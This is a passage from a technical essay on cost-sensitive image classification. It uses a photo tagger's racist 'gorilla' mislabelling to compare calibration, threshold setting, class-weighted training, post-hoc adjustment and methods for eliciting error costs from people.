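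The rule needs calibrated probabilities. Autor and colleagues also assume calibration when they derive the best way to apply costs after training. Lin notes that this approach lets a designer change the costs without retraining the network, but that good probabilities are often harder to obtain than good classifications.

*Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) uses a medical example to show how overconfidence can cancel the benefit of a cost-based threshold. Missing a case of osteoarthritis costs twice as much as a false alarm, so the threshold for diagnosing it is one in three. A group of patients with a true probability of 40 percent is therefore correctly diagnosed. An overconfident model that triples the logarithm of the odds gives the same patients a probability of 22.9 percent, so they go undiagnosed, as they would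 if both errors had equal costs.

The same distortion is much more harmful when the true probability is near 0 or 1. It turns a true chance of 1 in 100 that a photo shows a person into about 1 in 970,000. With *R* = 1,000, the system would calculate an expected cost of about 0.001 for posting "gorilla" and post it, when the true expected cost is 10.

With *R* = 1,000,000, the system must distinguish a one-in-a-million chance that an image shows a person from a one-in-a-hundred-thousand chance. The labels "gorilla" and "person" have practically the same expected cost at one in a million, but "gorilla" has ten times the expected cost of "person" at one in a hundred thousand. The corresponding probabilities for "gorilla" are 0.999999 and 0.99999, which the usual calibration error calculation puts in the same bin.

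Neural networks are seldom that well calibrated. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), a classifier with ten classes had an average top probability of 98.1 percent on 1,000 images but was right on only 92.4 percent. That gap is almost sixty times the margin of 0.1 percentage points that *R* = 1,000 leaves, but it is an average over all the images and doesn't show the gap for the most confident predictions. In *CropCop* (2026), a compact model that recognises 120 plant-health classes made 82 mistakes with more than 95 percent confidence and 18 with more than 99 percent, but none with more than 99.9 percent. This result is encouraging for *R* = 1,000 on familiar kinds of image, but it is little evidence about error rates as low as one in a million.

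Training is part of the cause. With unlimited examples, a network minimizes cross-entropy by giving the true probabilities, but a real training set is finite. *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) explains that a network can then get the lowest loss by separating the training examples perfectly and giving them extreme probabilities. Rare inputs are another problem. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) compared six methods, including several kinds of neural network, and found them reasonably well calibrated for most test data but generally not in the tails, where data are scarce. Photos of dark-skinned people in poor light are in the tails if the training set contains few of them.

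The standard repair is temperature scaling, which multiplies the log odds by a single number chosen on held-out data. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that it works well for current vision models on familiar data, but that repairs of this kind have important limits when the images differ severely from those in training. A small error in the multiplier also matters far more for extreme probabilities. A multiplier of 0.8 changes 70 percent to about 66 percent, but it changes one in a million to about one in 63,000.

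A calibrated network's probabilities can become inaccurate if the mix of photos changes. Elkan gives a formula for correcting them, which assumes that photos within each class look the same as before. Suppose the training set had equal numbers of gorillas and people, but users upload 10,000 photos of people for each photo of a gorilla. A probability of 0.9999 for "gorilla" then falls to about one half. Without this correction, a system with *R* = 1,000 would post "gorilla" on photos that have about an even chance of showing a person.

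### Setting the threshold by testing

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that when *R* is fixed, a classifier only needs to be calibrated at the threshold, because elsewhere the system only has to determine which side of the threshold a photo falls on. But the classifier's probabilities may be very unreliable at any other threshold, so the designer has to start again if the costs change.

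Checking even one extreme threshold takes a lot of data. If errors occur at a rate of one in *N*, a tester has about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 3*N* photos. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 high-scoring photos show a person, the tester needs about 3,000 such photos with no errors. For one in a million, the tester needs about 3 million.

Face recognition already works at this level. Biometric Update reported in March 2026 that the default setting in tests by NIST, the US standards agency, allows one false match in a million comparisons. NIST warns that the similarity scores in such systems are not probabilities of a match, and that thresholds depend on the developer, the algorithm and often its version. Ling and Sheng describe a similar approach for classifiers, called empirical thresholding. It searches for the best threshold on data and only needs the classifier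 to rank the examples accurately.

Large tests are easier to assemble for face matching than for photo tagging, because 1,500 photos of different people yield more than a million pairs, while a tagger gets only one test from each photo. But photos of people are plentiful, so a company could run its tagger on millions of them, inspect the few it labels "gorilla", and raise the threshold for that label until almost none receive it. The collection would have to include enough people of each skin tone in difficult lighting, since NIST notes that error rates can be higher for one demographic group than for another.

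### Calibration with unequal costs

*Cost-Aware Calibration of Classifiers* (Yang and Bi, 2025) studies a different response, which is to treat some errors in the probabilities themselves as worse than others. In its cancer example, underestimating a risk costs five times as much as overestimating it by the same amount. If the predicted risk is 70 percent, the cost is 0.1 when the true risk is 60 percent and 0.5 when it is 80 percent.

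Their main method, MetaCal, trains many copies of a classifier on resampled data and ranks their predictions for each example. At a cost ratio of 5 to 1, it takes the prediction five-sixths of the way up each ranking and trains a new model to reproduce these cautious figures. With decision trees as the classifiers, MetaCal led to lower costs than no calibration on all five public datasets tested. Isotonic regression, a common method that ignores the difference in costs, did worse than no calibration on all five. With random forests, isotonic regression helped on three datasets, and MetaCal did worse than no calibration on one.

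These experiments used a ratio of 5 to 1 and ten bins, so they do not show whether the method would work for grave errors. The lowest bin covers zero to 10 percent, so it cannot separate a risk of one in a million from one in twenty. At 1,000 to 1, MetaCal with its usual 100 copies would take the most pessimistic prediction. A designer should also be careful about using such figures in the expected-cost rule, because they are already inflated on purpose and multiplying them by *R* would count the same caution twice.

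### The price of caution

As *R* rises, the system misses more real gorillas. How many depends on how well the network separates them from people, which a simple model can illustrate. Suppose the strength of the evidence for "gorilla" over "person", measured as the logarithm of the odds, follows a bell curve with mean *m* for gorillas and −*m* for people, and that both curves have variance 2*m*. If the two kinds of photo are equally common, the resulting probabilities are perfectly calibrated. The share of gorillas missed is then

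$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln R - m}{\sqrt{2m}}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The table compares a weaker network (*m* = 12.5) with a stronger one (*m* = 32).

| *R* | Gorillas missed, weaker network | People labelled "gorilla" per million, weaker network | Gorillas missed, stronger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 6,200 | 0.003% |
| 10 | 2% | 1,500 | 0.01% |
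| 100 | 6% | 310 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 13% | 52 | 0.09% |
| 1,000,000 | 60% | 0.07 | 1.2% |

For the weaker network, raising *R* from 1 to 1,000 prevents more than 99 percent of the grave errors but misses about an eighth of the gorillas. Raising it to 1,000,000 prevents nearly all of the remaining 52 insults per million photos of people, but also misses almost half of all the gorillas. At a given *R*, the network misses more gorillas when they are rare. If photos of people are 1,000 times as common as photos of gorillas, setting *R* at 1,000 misses as many gorillas as the last row shows, because the evidence must outweigh both *R* and the rarity of gorillas.

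CropCop's tests show a similar pattern of diminishing returns. When the original model kept only its most confident predictions, cutting the share kept from 98 to 95 percent raised accuracy from 99.45 to 99.81 percent, but cutting it further to 80 percent raised accuracy only to 99.82 percent. The least confident predictions contained many of the errors, so the further cut discarded mostly correct answers.

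A good enough network can be extremely cautious and still miss few correct answers. At NIST's setting of one false match in a million, a face recognition algorithm from the company Iris ID missed 1.08 percent of true matches in one category, and more than a hundred algorithms did better. Comparing two faces is a different task from labelling a photo, so the figure does not carry over directly, but better separation also reduces both kinds of error in the model above. Zunger's plan to improve the recognition of dark-skinned faces could therefore have spared people the insult and let the app keep more of its correct gorilla labels.

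## Building the costs into training

The expected-cost rule changes how the system uses the network's probabilities, but not the network itself. A designer can also build the costs into training, in the hope that the network will learn most about the costliest mistakes. The usual ways are to weight the loss, resample or relabel the training photos, or replace the loss with one that uses the whole cost matrix.

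### Class weights

In the most common form of weighted training, the designer gives each class *i* a weight *w(i)* and multiplies the loss on every training photo by the weight of its true class, so the loss on a photo of class *i* becomes −*w(i)* log *p(i)*. If "person" has a weight of 1,000, each photo of a person counts as much as 1,000 unweighted copies of it. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) uses a version of this method. It weights each training example by 1 + λ*c*, where *c* is the cost of the failure and λ controls how much the costs matter, and then rescales the weights to average 1.

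A network trained with weights no longer outputs ordinary probabilities. Autor and colleagues show that if the true probabilities are *p(i)*, the outputs with the lowest expected weighted loss are

$$p_w(i) = \frac{w(i)\,p(i)}{\sum_k w(k)\,p(k)}$$

The formula multiplies each probability by the weight of its class and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a photo is 99.4 percent likely to show a dog, 0.5 percent a person and 0.1 percent a gorilla. If the designer puts a weight of 1,000 on "person" to stop the system from calling people gorillas, and leaves the other two labels at 1, the best output for "person" is 83 percent. The system then labels the photo "person", although it almost certainly shows a dog. Under the cost matrix that raises only the gorilla cell, the system would choose "dog", which has an expected cost of 0.006, compared with 0.995 for "person".

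This happens because a class weight multiplies a whole row of the matrix. Since cross-entropy ignores which wrong label gets the remaining probability, the weight makes every wrong label for a person equally expensive:

| Cost when the photo shows a person | Predicted person | Predicted gorilla | Predicted dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the designer wants | 0 | 1,000 | 1 |
| What a class weight of 1,000 gives | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

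Leaving the weight on "person" at 1 and cutting the weight on "gorilla" to a thousandth works better. The system then posts "gorilla" only when that label is more than 1,000 times as probable as any other, and the choice between "person" and "dog" doesn't change. But this weighting treats calling a chimpanzee a gorilla as just as serious as calling a person a gorilla. The earlier photo that showed either a gorilla or, less probably, a chimpanzee would now be labeled "chimpanzee", although the expected-cost rule would label it "gorilla". Errors on gorilla photos would also add very little to the training loss, so the network may not learn what gorillas look like.

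Several researchers have tried to convert a full cost matrix into class weights. The oldest scheme that Autor and colleagues describe adds up each row, which gives "person" a weight of 1,001. A designer who assigned a cost of 1,000 to calling a person a dog and 1 to calling a person a gorilla would get the same weight. Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe (2025), in *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency*, call such conversions lossy because matrices that require different decisions can produce identical weights.

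Zhou and Liu's 2010 scheme weights the classes so that, for each pair, the ratio of their weights matches the ratio of the costs of mistaking each class for the other. No set of weights can do this for the gorilla matrix, because "person" would have to weigh 1,000 times as much as "gorilla" while both weighed the same as "dog". In such cases, Zhou and Liu break the task into two-class problems.

### Resampling and relabelling

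A designer can get a similar effect by changing the training data. Zadrozny, Langford and Abe (2003) proposed a method called costing, which begins with rejection sampling. Empulse's software guide, *Cost-Proportionate Sampling*, describes rejection sampling as drawing examples and keeping each with a probability proportional to its cost. Costing trains a classifier on the kept examples, repeats the process with fresh draws and combines the resulting classifiers.

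Sampling examples in proportion to their cost wastes data when the costs are very unequal. Suppose a collection has 100,000 photos of people, with a cost of 1,000 each, and 900,000 other photos, with a cost of 1 each. Each draw keeps all the photos of people but only about 900 of the others, so ten draws would use at most about 9,000 of the 900,000.

The alternative to discarding examples is to copy those that are costly to misclassify. *C4.5, Class Imbalance, and Cost Sensitivity* (Drummond and Holte, 2003) tested both approaches with a popular program for building decision trees. It found that copying often made little difference to performance when the costs changed, and that discarding worked better. *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal* (Maloof, 2003) found in one application that resampling, moving the threshold and adjusting the cost matrix all offered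 the same trade-offs between false alarms and misses.

MetaCost, which Pedro Domingos published in 1999, keeps the photos and changes their labels. As Autor and colleagues describe it, the method has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Use its probabilities to find the label with the lowest expected cost for each training photo, and give the photo that label.
3. Train the final classifier on the relabelled photos.

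MetaCost can use the whole matrix, so any faults in the matrix affect the new labels. With the gorilla matrix, it would relabel the earlier photo as "dog" despite the 96 percent chance that it shows a gorilla, and the final classifier would learn that odd choice. Autor and colleagues point out that the designer must also retrain the classifier whenever the costs change. If the first classifier has memorised its training photos, it will give nearly all the probability to their original labels, and MetaCost will change hardly any of them.

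### Losses that take the whole matrix

Resampling can represent a full matrix if one photo can enter the new collection under several labels. Autor and colleagues credit Xia and colleagues (2009) with such a method. For example, a photo of a person could go in 1,000 times as "person", 999 times as "dog" and never as "gorilla", each count being 1,000 minus the label's cost. But the network would then have to detect the difference between 1,000 and 999 copies to avoid calling people dogs.

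Autor and colleagues propose a loss that uses the matrix without any copying, which they call doubly-weighted cross-entropy. For a photo whose true class is *i*, it is

$$-\sum_j C(i,j)\,\log p(j)$$

With this loss, a larger output for a label means a higher expected cost of posting it, so on a photo of a person the loss is small when the output for "gorilla" is large. The best output for each label is its share of the total expected cost, and the system posts the label with the smallest output. For the unclear photo, the expected costs were 0.55 for "person", 450.05 for "gorilla" and 0.95 for "dog". The best outputs are therefore 0.12, 99.67 and 0.21 percent, and the system posts "person". Autor and colleagues used only class weights in their own experiments, so their results do not show how well this loss works in practice.

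*Risk-Calibrated Learning* uses weights that depend on the mistake the network is currently making, and these also allow a separate cost for each cell of the cost matrix. But once the network labels every training photo of a person correctly, the penalty for labeling a person "gorilla" no longer applies, even if the network would still make that mistake on unfamiliar photos.

### Why weights can fade

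A related problem is that ordinary class weights can have less effect in large networks. A small model usually has to get some training examples wrong, and the weights affect which ones. A large network can often fit all of them, so it does not have to misclassify a dog to classify a person correctly.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. They weighted the two classes at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256 and trained for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training images. Early on, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network labeled as dogs. By the end, most of the ratios had no visible effect. On average, 82 percent of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on a test image's label, compared with 78 percent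 of networks that differed only in their random starting points. The effect of the weights faded even when Byrd and Lipton mislabeled 5 percent of the training images.

The reason lies in the shape of cross-entropy. Let *z* be the gap between the network's raw score for the correct label and its score for the only other label. When *z* is large, the loss is close to *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>, and a weight of 1,000 changes it to

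$$1{,}000\,e^{-z} = e^{-(z-6.9)}$$

The weight therefore has the same effect as requiring an extra 6.9 points of score. This is large when typical gaps are about 5 but minor when they are in the hundreds. A network that already fits its training photos can keep lowering the loss by making its scores larger, so the weights matter less and less. Xu, Ye and Ruan later gave a formal account of the effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021).

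Engineers stop training many networks before this happens. Byrd and Lipton note that engineers usually fine-tune the language model BERT for three or four epochs, but its predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle when the weights were extreme. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, studied the early stage with four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but not the rare ones until step 183. With larger weights on the rare digits, it had improved on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, training with and without weights eventually reaches the same result. If a photo tagger has few training photos of dark-skinned people, extra weight on those photos could therefore help it learn from them sooner, but could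 not supply the variety that more photos would.

Byrd and Lipton restored some of the effect with L2 regularisation, which penalises large internal numbers and so stops the scores growing without limit. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not help. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same difference between the two methods on CIFAR-10. Byrd and Lipton were not satisfied with L2 regularisation as a remedy, because a cost's influence then depends on an unrelated setting that the designer has no principled way to choose. Discarding training examples had a lasting effect in their experiments, which is an argument for resampling when there are plenty of photos.

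Another remedy is to change the loss. If it falls in proportion to 1/*z* instead of *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>, an example with a weight of 1,000 needs a gap 1,000 times as large as an example with a weight of 1 to reach the same loss, and this ratio does not shrink as the scores grow. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) tested losses of this type on networks that fit their training data perfectly. With weights, these losses did significantly better than cross-entropy in every case.

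Designers can also keep most of a large network fixed and retrain only its last layer. In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) found that weights can still give a rare class and a common one the same error rate in this setting, but that they need to be larger than the usual formula suggests. If the rare class makes up 20 percent of the examples, the usual weight for it is 4, but their formula gives 7 when the layer has one adjustable number for every five examples. With more than two for every five, no weight makes the error rates equal. A designer who sets the weight to the ratio of the costs could similarly get less protection than intended.

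### Choosing and learning

Autor and colleagues found a different problem, which can appear in the first few epochs. They tested what they call the aligned learning premise, the idea that a network will serve people's aims better if its training loss reflects those aims. They trained each network once with weighted cross-entropy and once with ordinary cross-entropy. They then applied the weights to the outputs of the version trained with ordinary cross-entropy, using the formula for *p<sub>w</sub>* above, and compared the two versions' weighted loss on test images.

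In the medical experiments, a 121-layer network diagnosed 91,324 chest X-rays, each showing one disease or none. In the non-medical experiments, a vision transformer, a newer type of network, labelled images from CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. One class in each experiment had 99 times the weight of any other. For the CIFAR experiments, the researchers chose the hardest class, because the network was already almost perfect on the rest. They also ran an X-ray experiment that instead weighted each disease by its rarity. The table gives averages over five runs of each method.

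| Class with extra weight | Loss, weighted training | Loss, post-hoc adjustment | Reduction in loss | Gain in classification utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 6.96% | 5.82% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.49% | 0% |
| Infiltration (dense areas in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.40% | 0% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.22% | 2.25% |
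| All diseases, by rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 3.73% | 4.00% |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.10% |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.94% |

Post-hoc adjustment had a lower average loss than weighted training in every experiment, and in all but the infiltration experiment its worst run beat the best run of weighted training. Fading weights cannot explain this, because the researchers compared each method at its best point in training, and for pneumonia post-hoc adjustment was ahead after every epoch. Without the adjustment, however, ordinary training had a higher weighted loss on pneumonia than weighted training did.

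The last column, classification utility, is more relevant to a photo tagger because it credits each correct final label according to its weight, whereas the loss also reflects changes in probability that don't change the label. The gains in utility were much smaller, and two of the seven were zero. For cats, the loss fell by 27.3 percent but utility rose only from 0.988 to 0.989. The experiments therefore support the claim that weighted training produces worse probabilities more strongly than the claim that it produces many more bad labels.

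Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two tasks that the loss controls: choosing what to output, given what the network has learned about an image, and learning to tell images apart. Weights have the right effect on choosing, since the outputs in the formula for *p<sub>w</sub>* lead to the right decisions if the underlying probabilities are accurate. But the weights can weaken the incentive to learn, meaning how much the loss falls when the network improves those probabilities.

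With a weight ratio of 99 to 1, the formula turns a 10 percent chance of pneumonia into an output of 91.7 percent and a 90 percent chance into 99.9 percent. The network should give a high output in both cases, so telling them apart reduces its loss only a little. Suppose each X-ray in a group looks 50 percent likely to show pneumonia, but a faint shadow would let the network split the group into one half at 90 percent and one half at 10 percent. The table shows how much this split would reduce the average loss in ordinary and weighted training. The weighted version uses weights of 1.98 and 0.02, which have the same average as the weights in ordinary training.

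| Training loss | Before the split | After the split | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| Weighted 99 to 1 | 0.056 | 0.039 | 0.017 |

The same discovery lowers the weighted loss by less than a twentieth as much. Training changes the network in whatever direction lowers the loss, so the shadow has much less influence on what the network learns. Making all the weights larger does not fix this, because engineers would have to make each training step smaller to compensate.

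A doctor who weighs the errors 99 to 1 should act on any chance of pneumonia above 1 percent, so the discovery doesn't change the decision if it only moves a patient from 50 percent to 10 or 90 percent. It may still be useful later in training, possibly because networks learn gradually. A feature that separates 10 percent from 90 percent early on may later help to separate 0.1 percent from 2 percent, where the decision does change. Autor and colleagues' experiments do not test this explanation directly. Autor and colleagues also note that weights increase the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities, so weighted training could be the better choice when the early stages of learning are very easy. Telling people from gorillas may be such a task for a good modern network, since most photos of either are unmistakable.

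### When the model is too simple

Post-hoc adjustment relies on the model's probabilities, and some models are too simple to represent the true probabilities. Finocchiaro and colleagues construct an example with two measurements, *x*₁ and *x*₂, in which the chance of the positive class depends on the ratio *x*₁/*x*₂. A linear model can only add multiples of the two measurements, so it cannot compute a ratio. With ordinary cross-entropy, the best linear model ignores *x*₂.

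On a graph with *x*₁ on the horizontal axis, every threshold for that model is a vertical line. But when the two kinds of mistake have different costs, the best boundary is a sloping line, and changing the threshold only moves the vertical line left or right. A model trained with the costs can learn the right slope. Weighted training does better here because it only has to find one good boundary, while ordinary training is meant to produce accurate probabilities everywhere and fails to do so.

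Finocchiaro and colleagues then compared class weights with an embedding loss, which is made of straight-line segments and built from the full cost matrix. They trained linear models on 500 examples from each of several datasets and averaged the results over 100 random repetitions. The table gives the average cost of the resulting decisions, so lower is better.

| Task | Ordinary cross-entropy | With threshold search afterwards | Weighted cross-entropy | Embedding loss |
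|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed example, 2 classes | 0.412 | 0.395 | 0.364 | 0.353 |
| German loans, 2 classes | 0.796 | 0.685 | 0.627 | 0.625 |
| Student performance, 3 classes | 0.785 | 0.841 | 0.782 | 0.792 |
| Diabetes, 3 classes | 0.726 | 0.741 | 0.746 | 0.716 |

With two classes, both kinds of cost-based training did better than adjusting the threshold afterwards. However, accuracy fell from 69 percent with ordinary cross-entropy to 50 percent with weighted cross-entropy on the loan data. With three classes the results are mixed, and many of the differences are within the margin of error. The threshold search worsened results in both three-class tasks, perhaps because good thresholds are harder to find with more classes. Autor and colleagues calculated the adjustment from a formula instead of searching for it, so the two sets of experiments tested slightly different methods. The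 advantage of the embedding loss shrank when Finocchiaro and colleagues used a four-layer network instead of a linear model.

Model size does not explain every result. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, studied costs that vary from one example to the next, so that a mistake on a clear-cut case costs more than one on a borderline case. They compared ordinary training with training that weighted each example by its cost:

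- For photos of turkeys with possible injuries, weighting reduced the cost-weighted error by 14.5 percent.
- For photos of wild and cultivated plants, it increased the error by 6.6 percent.
- For toxic comments and high blood pressure, it made almost no difference.

The turkey and plant experiments both used a simple linear classifier on top of a fixed network, but their results went in opposite directions. In both, the margins of error for the two methods overlap, so part of the difference may be chance. When Kang and Mussmann retrained the whole network on the plant photos, weighting reduced the error from 9.34 to 8.77 percent. Zadrozny and colleagues' resampling method, called costing, raised the error on toxic comments from 1.76 to 2.34 percent and slightly lowered it on blood pressure. Setting thresholds from the costs also didn't help consistently.

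Kang and Mussmann suggest that weighting helps when the network can predict from the input how costly a mistake would be. Weighting reduced the error by 20 percent on artificial data designed to make that prediction easy. For the gorilla label, the cost of a mistake depends mainly on whether the photo shows a person. A network can usually predict this, but the grave errors come from the photos where it cannot.

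### Which approach to use

For a photo tagger built on a large network, post-hoc adjustment is the better starting point. It can use every cell of the matrix and does not require retraining when a disputed cost changes, but the designer has to check that the probabilities are accurate at the extremes. If the company already has a network trained with class weights, it can reverse Autor and colleagues' formula to recover the ordinary probabilities, dividing each output by the weight of its class and rescaling the results. This works as long as the network learned its weighted outputs well.

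Weighted training makes more sense for a small model, such as one that must run on a cheap camera, especially if it has only two labels and its costs are unlikely to change. The designer should compare several weights on held-out photos, because the best weight may differ from the ratio of the costs. Retraining the last layer of a large network is an intermediate case, where weights can work but may need to be larger than that ratio.

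Weighted training also has an advantage when the cost depends on something the designer knows only about the training photos. In *Binary Choice with Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment*, Babii, Chen and colleagues (2021) weight each example by how much worse the wrong decision would be than the right one, and allow this difference to depend on the person's social group. They prove that such weights lead to sound two-class decisions under certain conditions, and apply the method to racial justice in pretrial detention decisions. A designer deciding whether to apply the label "ape" could similarly give extra weight to training photos of people who have described themselves as Black. The finished system would not need to estimate anyone's race to look up a cost, although the network might still learn to respond to skin colour.

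None of these experiments concerned dignitary harm. The comparisons between weighted training and post-hoc adjustment used fixed cost ratios of at most 99 to 1, far below the 1,000 to 1 or 1,000,000 to 1 that a designer might choose for a grave error. They also measured average losses and costs, which could improve even as one rare confusion became more common. To choose between the methods for the gorilla label, a company would have to train a network each way, set both to find the same share of real gorillas, run them on millions of photos of people, and count how many of those photos each labels "gorilla".

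## Obtaining the costs from people

Weighted training and post-hoc adjustment both need a cost matrix, so someone has to supply the numbers. The usual advice, which *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) repeats, is to consult experts in the task. This is manageable for three labels, which have six possible confusions, but 1,000 labels have 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 possible confusions. At ten seconds each, one expert would need about 2,775 hours, which is well over a year of full-time work.

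A designer who is worried about dignitary harm can ask people only for the costs of errors on photos of people, where most insulting errors occur. In the cost matrix, that means 999 cells if the single label "person" covers everyone, or 49,950 if 50 labels, such as "waiter" and "bride", describe people. The designer can use a formula to fill the other cells, which still need numbers because the costs of neighbouring errors affect which label the system posts.

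### Costs from a hierarchy of labels

The best-known formula uses a tree that sorts the labels into increasingly broad categories. Bertinetto and colleagues measured the severity of a mistake by the height of the lowest common ancestor, which is the smallest category that contains both the true label and the predicted one. Confusing two breeds of terrier is a mild mistake because they share a category low in the tree, whereas confusing a terrier with a lorry is severe because they share only categories near the top. One of their trees, adapted from the word database WordNet, has 608 labels, so the formula gives costs for all 369,056 possible mistakes at once.

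Researchers still measure severity this way. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) scores an error by how many ranks of the biological classification one must climb from the right answer to reach a group that also contains the wrong one. Naming the wrong frog family scores 1, and answering "mouse" scores 3.

If we count up from the species in the same way, calling a human a gorilla scores 2, because both belong to the great ape family. Calling a human a dog scores 4, because the lowest of these ranks they share is the class of mammals. The racist insult therefore gets half the cost of the dog error. WordNet does slightly better because it places "person" and "animal" side by side under "organism", which makes gorilla and dog equally distant from person. Neither tree records how people have used the word "gorilla" against Black people.

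A designer could draw a different tree. *Hierarchical Scoring for Machine Learning Classifier Error Impact Evaluation* (Lanus, Wolodkin and Freeman, 2025) allows the tree to reflect an operator's own view of which mistakes are worse. But if the cost is the height of the lowest common ancestor, no tree can represent the gorilla matrix. Suppose "person" and "gorilla" meet at a height of 1,000, and "person" and "dog" meet at a height of 1. "Dog" is then on the same branch as "person", so "dog" and "gorilla" also meet at 1,000, and confusing the two animals costs as much as calling a person a gorilla. Calling a gorilla a person would also cost 1,000, because two labels have the same lowest common ancestor whichever of them is correct.

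Costs that ignore visual resemblance may also be harder to learn. Bertinetto and colleagues trained networks on a randomly shuffled version of the tree. Measured by the shuffled tree, these networks' mistakes were far more severe than those of networks trained on the real tree and measured by it. A designer who trains a network on costs drawn from social history may have the same problem.

Tree-based costs need care even for ordinary errors. One of Bertinetto and colleagues' training methods reduced the average severity of a mistake on the WordNet labels from 6.97 to 6.58 but raised the error rate from 31.6 to 37.2 percent. Averaged over all photos, with correct labels counting as zero, the cost rose from 2.20 to 2.45. Karthik and colleagues found that such methods lower the average severity largely by adding mild mistakes, while severe ones remain about as common. *Learning Hierarchy Aware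 Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) similarly reports that four earlier methods had a lower average severity than its own method but made many more mistakes at every level. Averaging over all photos prevents extra mild mistakes from lowering the score, but *Hier-COS* (2025) argues that this average mostly follows the error rate and depends on the shape of the tree.

A tree can provide reasonable default costs for confusions between animals or pieces of furniture, but the designer has to ask someone for the costs in the rows that describe people.

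### Ratings, comparisons and indifference questions

The simplest method is to have people rate each error, for instance from 0 to 9. Ratings are quick to collect but hard to convert into costs, because the expected-cost rule uses how many times worse one error is than another. Suppose people rate an ordinary error 1 and the gorilla error 9. Taken literally, the gorilla error is nine times as bad. If each point on the scale stands for a doubling, it is 256 times as bad, and if each point stands for a tripling, it is 6,561 times as bad. The designer has to choose between these readings without guidance from the ratings. A respondent who thinks the error is 1,000 times worse also cannot express that on a scale that ends at 9.

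Ratings can also measure the wrong thing. Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, had 225 people each look at the output of one of five made-up classifiers that labelled sentences as describing a laptop or a jacket. Three were right 73 percent of the time, but one made its mistakes on easy sentences, such as "it needs to have lots of pockets and a hood too", one on difficult sentences, and one on sentences that fitted either label. People judged the first the least accurate and the last the most accurate. Someone who rates how bad a mistake is may therefore be rating how obvious it is. The gorilla error is both obvious and insulting, so a question about it should name the harm, for instance by asking how insulting the label would be to the person in the photo.

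Another method is to show people two errors and ask which is worse. Many people find this easier than giving a score, but the answers produce only a ranking. The gorilla error could come first whether it was twice or a million times as bad as the next error. Ranking all 999 errors in the "person" row would also be slow, requiring about 8,500 comparisons. The method is more useful for finding the few errors that deserve a closer look.

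In an indifference question, the interviewer asks how many mislabelled dogs are as bad as one person labelled a gorilla. The answer is the cost ratio. The interviewer can also find it through yes-or-no questions, first asking whether the insult is worse than 1,000 mislabelled dogs, then trying about 32,000 if the answer is yes or 32 if it is no. The range from 1 to about a million spans twenty doublings, so five questions are enough to find the ratio to within a factor of two.

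An interviewer can also ask how sure the app should be before it posts "gorilla". By the threshold formula, an answer of 99.9 percent implies a ratio of 999. Elkan and *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) both show that only one number matters when there are two labels, so the two questions measure the same quantity and the interviewer can use one to check the other. A respondent who says 1,000 dogs but is satisfied with 95 percent certainty, which implies a ratio of 19, probably has no settled view or has misunderstood one of the questions.

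There is little evidence on how well people answer such questions. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, asked ten people whether it was worse to miss many cancers or to raise many false alarms, and then how many times worse. All ten could answer the first question, but none could answer the second with full confidence. Some people may refuse to name any number when the error is an insult.

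### Metric elicitation

Ali and colleagues were testing metric elicitation, a method that works out the costs of errors from people's choices instead of asking people to state them. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2018) proposed and named the method in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*. Respondents see how often each of two classifiers makes each kind of mistake, then choose the classifier they prefer.

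With two labels, each cost ratio has its own best threshold, so finding the ratio means finding the threshold that the respondent likes best. The designer begins with a network that outputs probabilities and gets a range of classifiers from it by changing the threshold for posting "gorilla". At a low threshold the system finds more gorillas but insults more people. As the threshold rises, the respondent's satisfaction should increase up to a single peak and then decrease. The search for that peak works as follows:

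1. Mark five evenly spaced thresholds, at first 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.
2. Count the mistakes that the network makes on test photos at each threshold.
3. Ask the respondent to choose between each neighbouring pair, which takes four questions.
4. Keep the half of the range that surrounds the peak, and discard the rest.
5. Repeat the process on the remaining half until it is narrow enough.

For example, someone who considers the insult three times as bad as a missed gorilla has a best threshold of 0.75. In the first round, this person prefers 0.25 to 0, 0.5 to 0.25, and 0.75 to both 0.5 and 1. The peak is near 0.75, so the search continues between 0.5 and 1.

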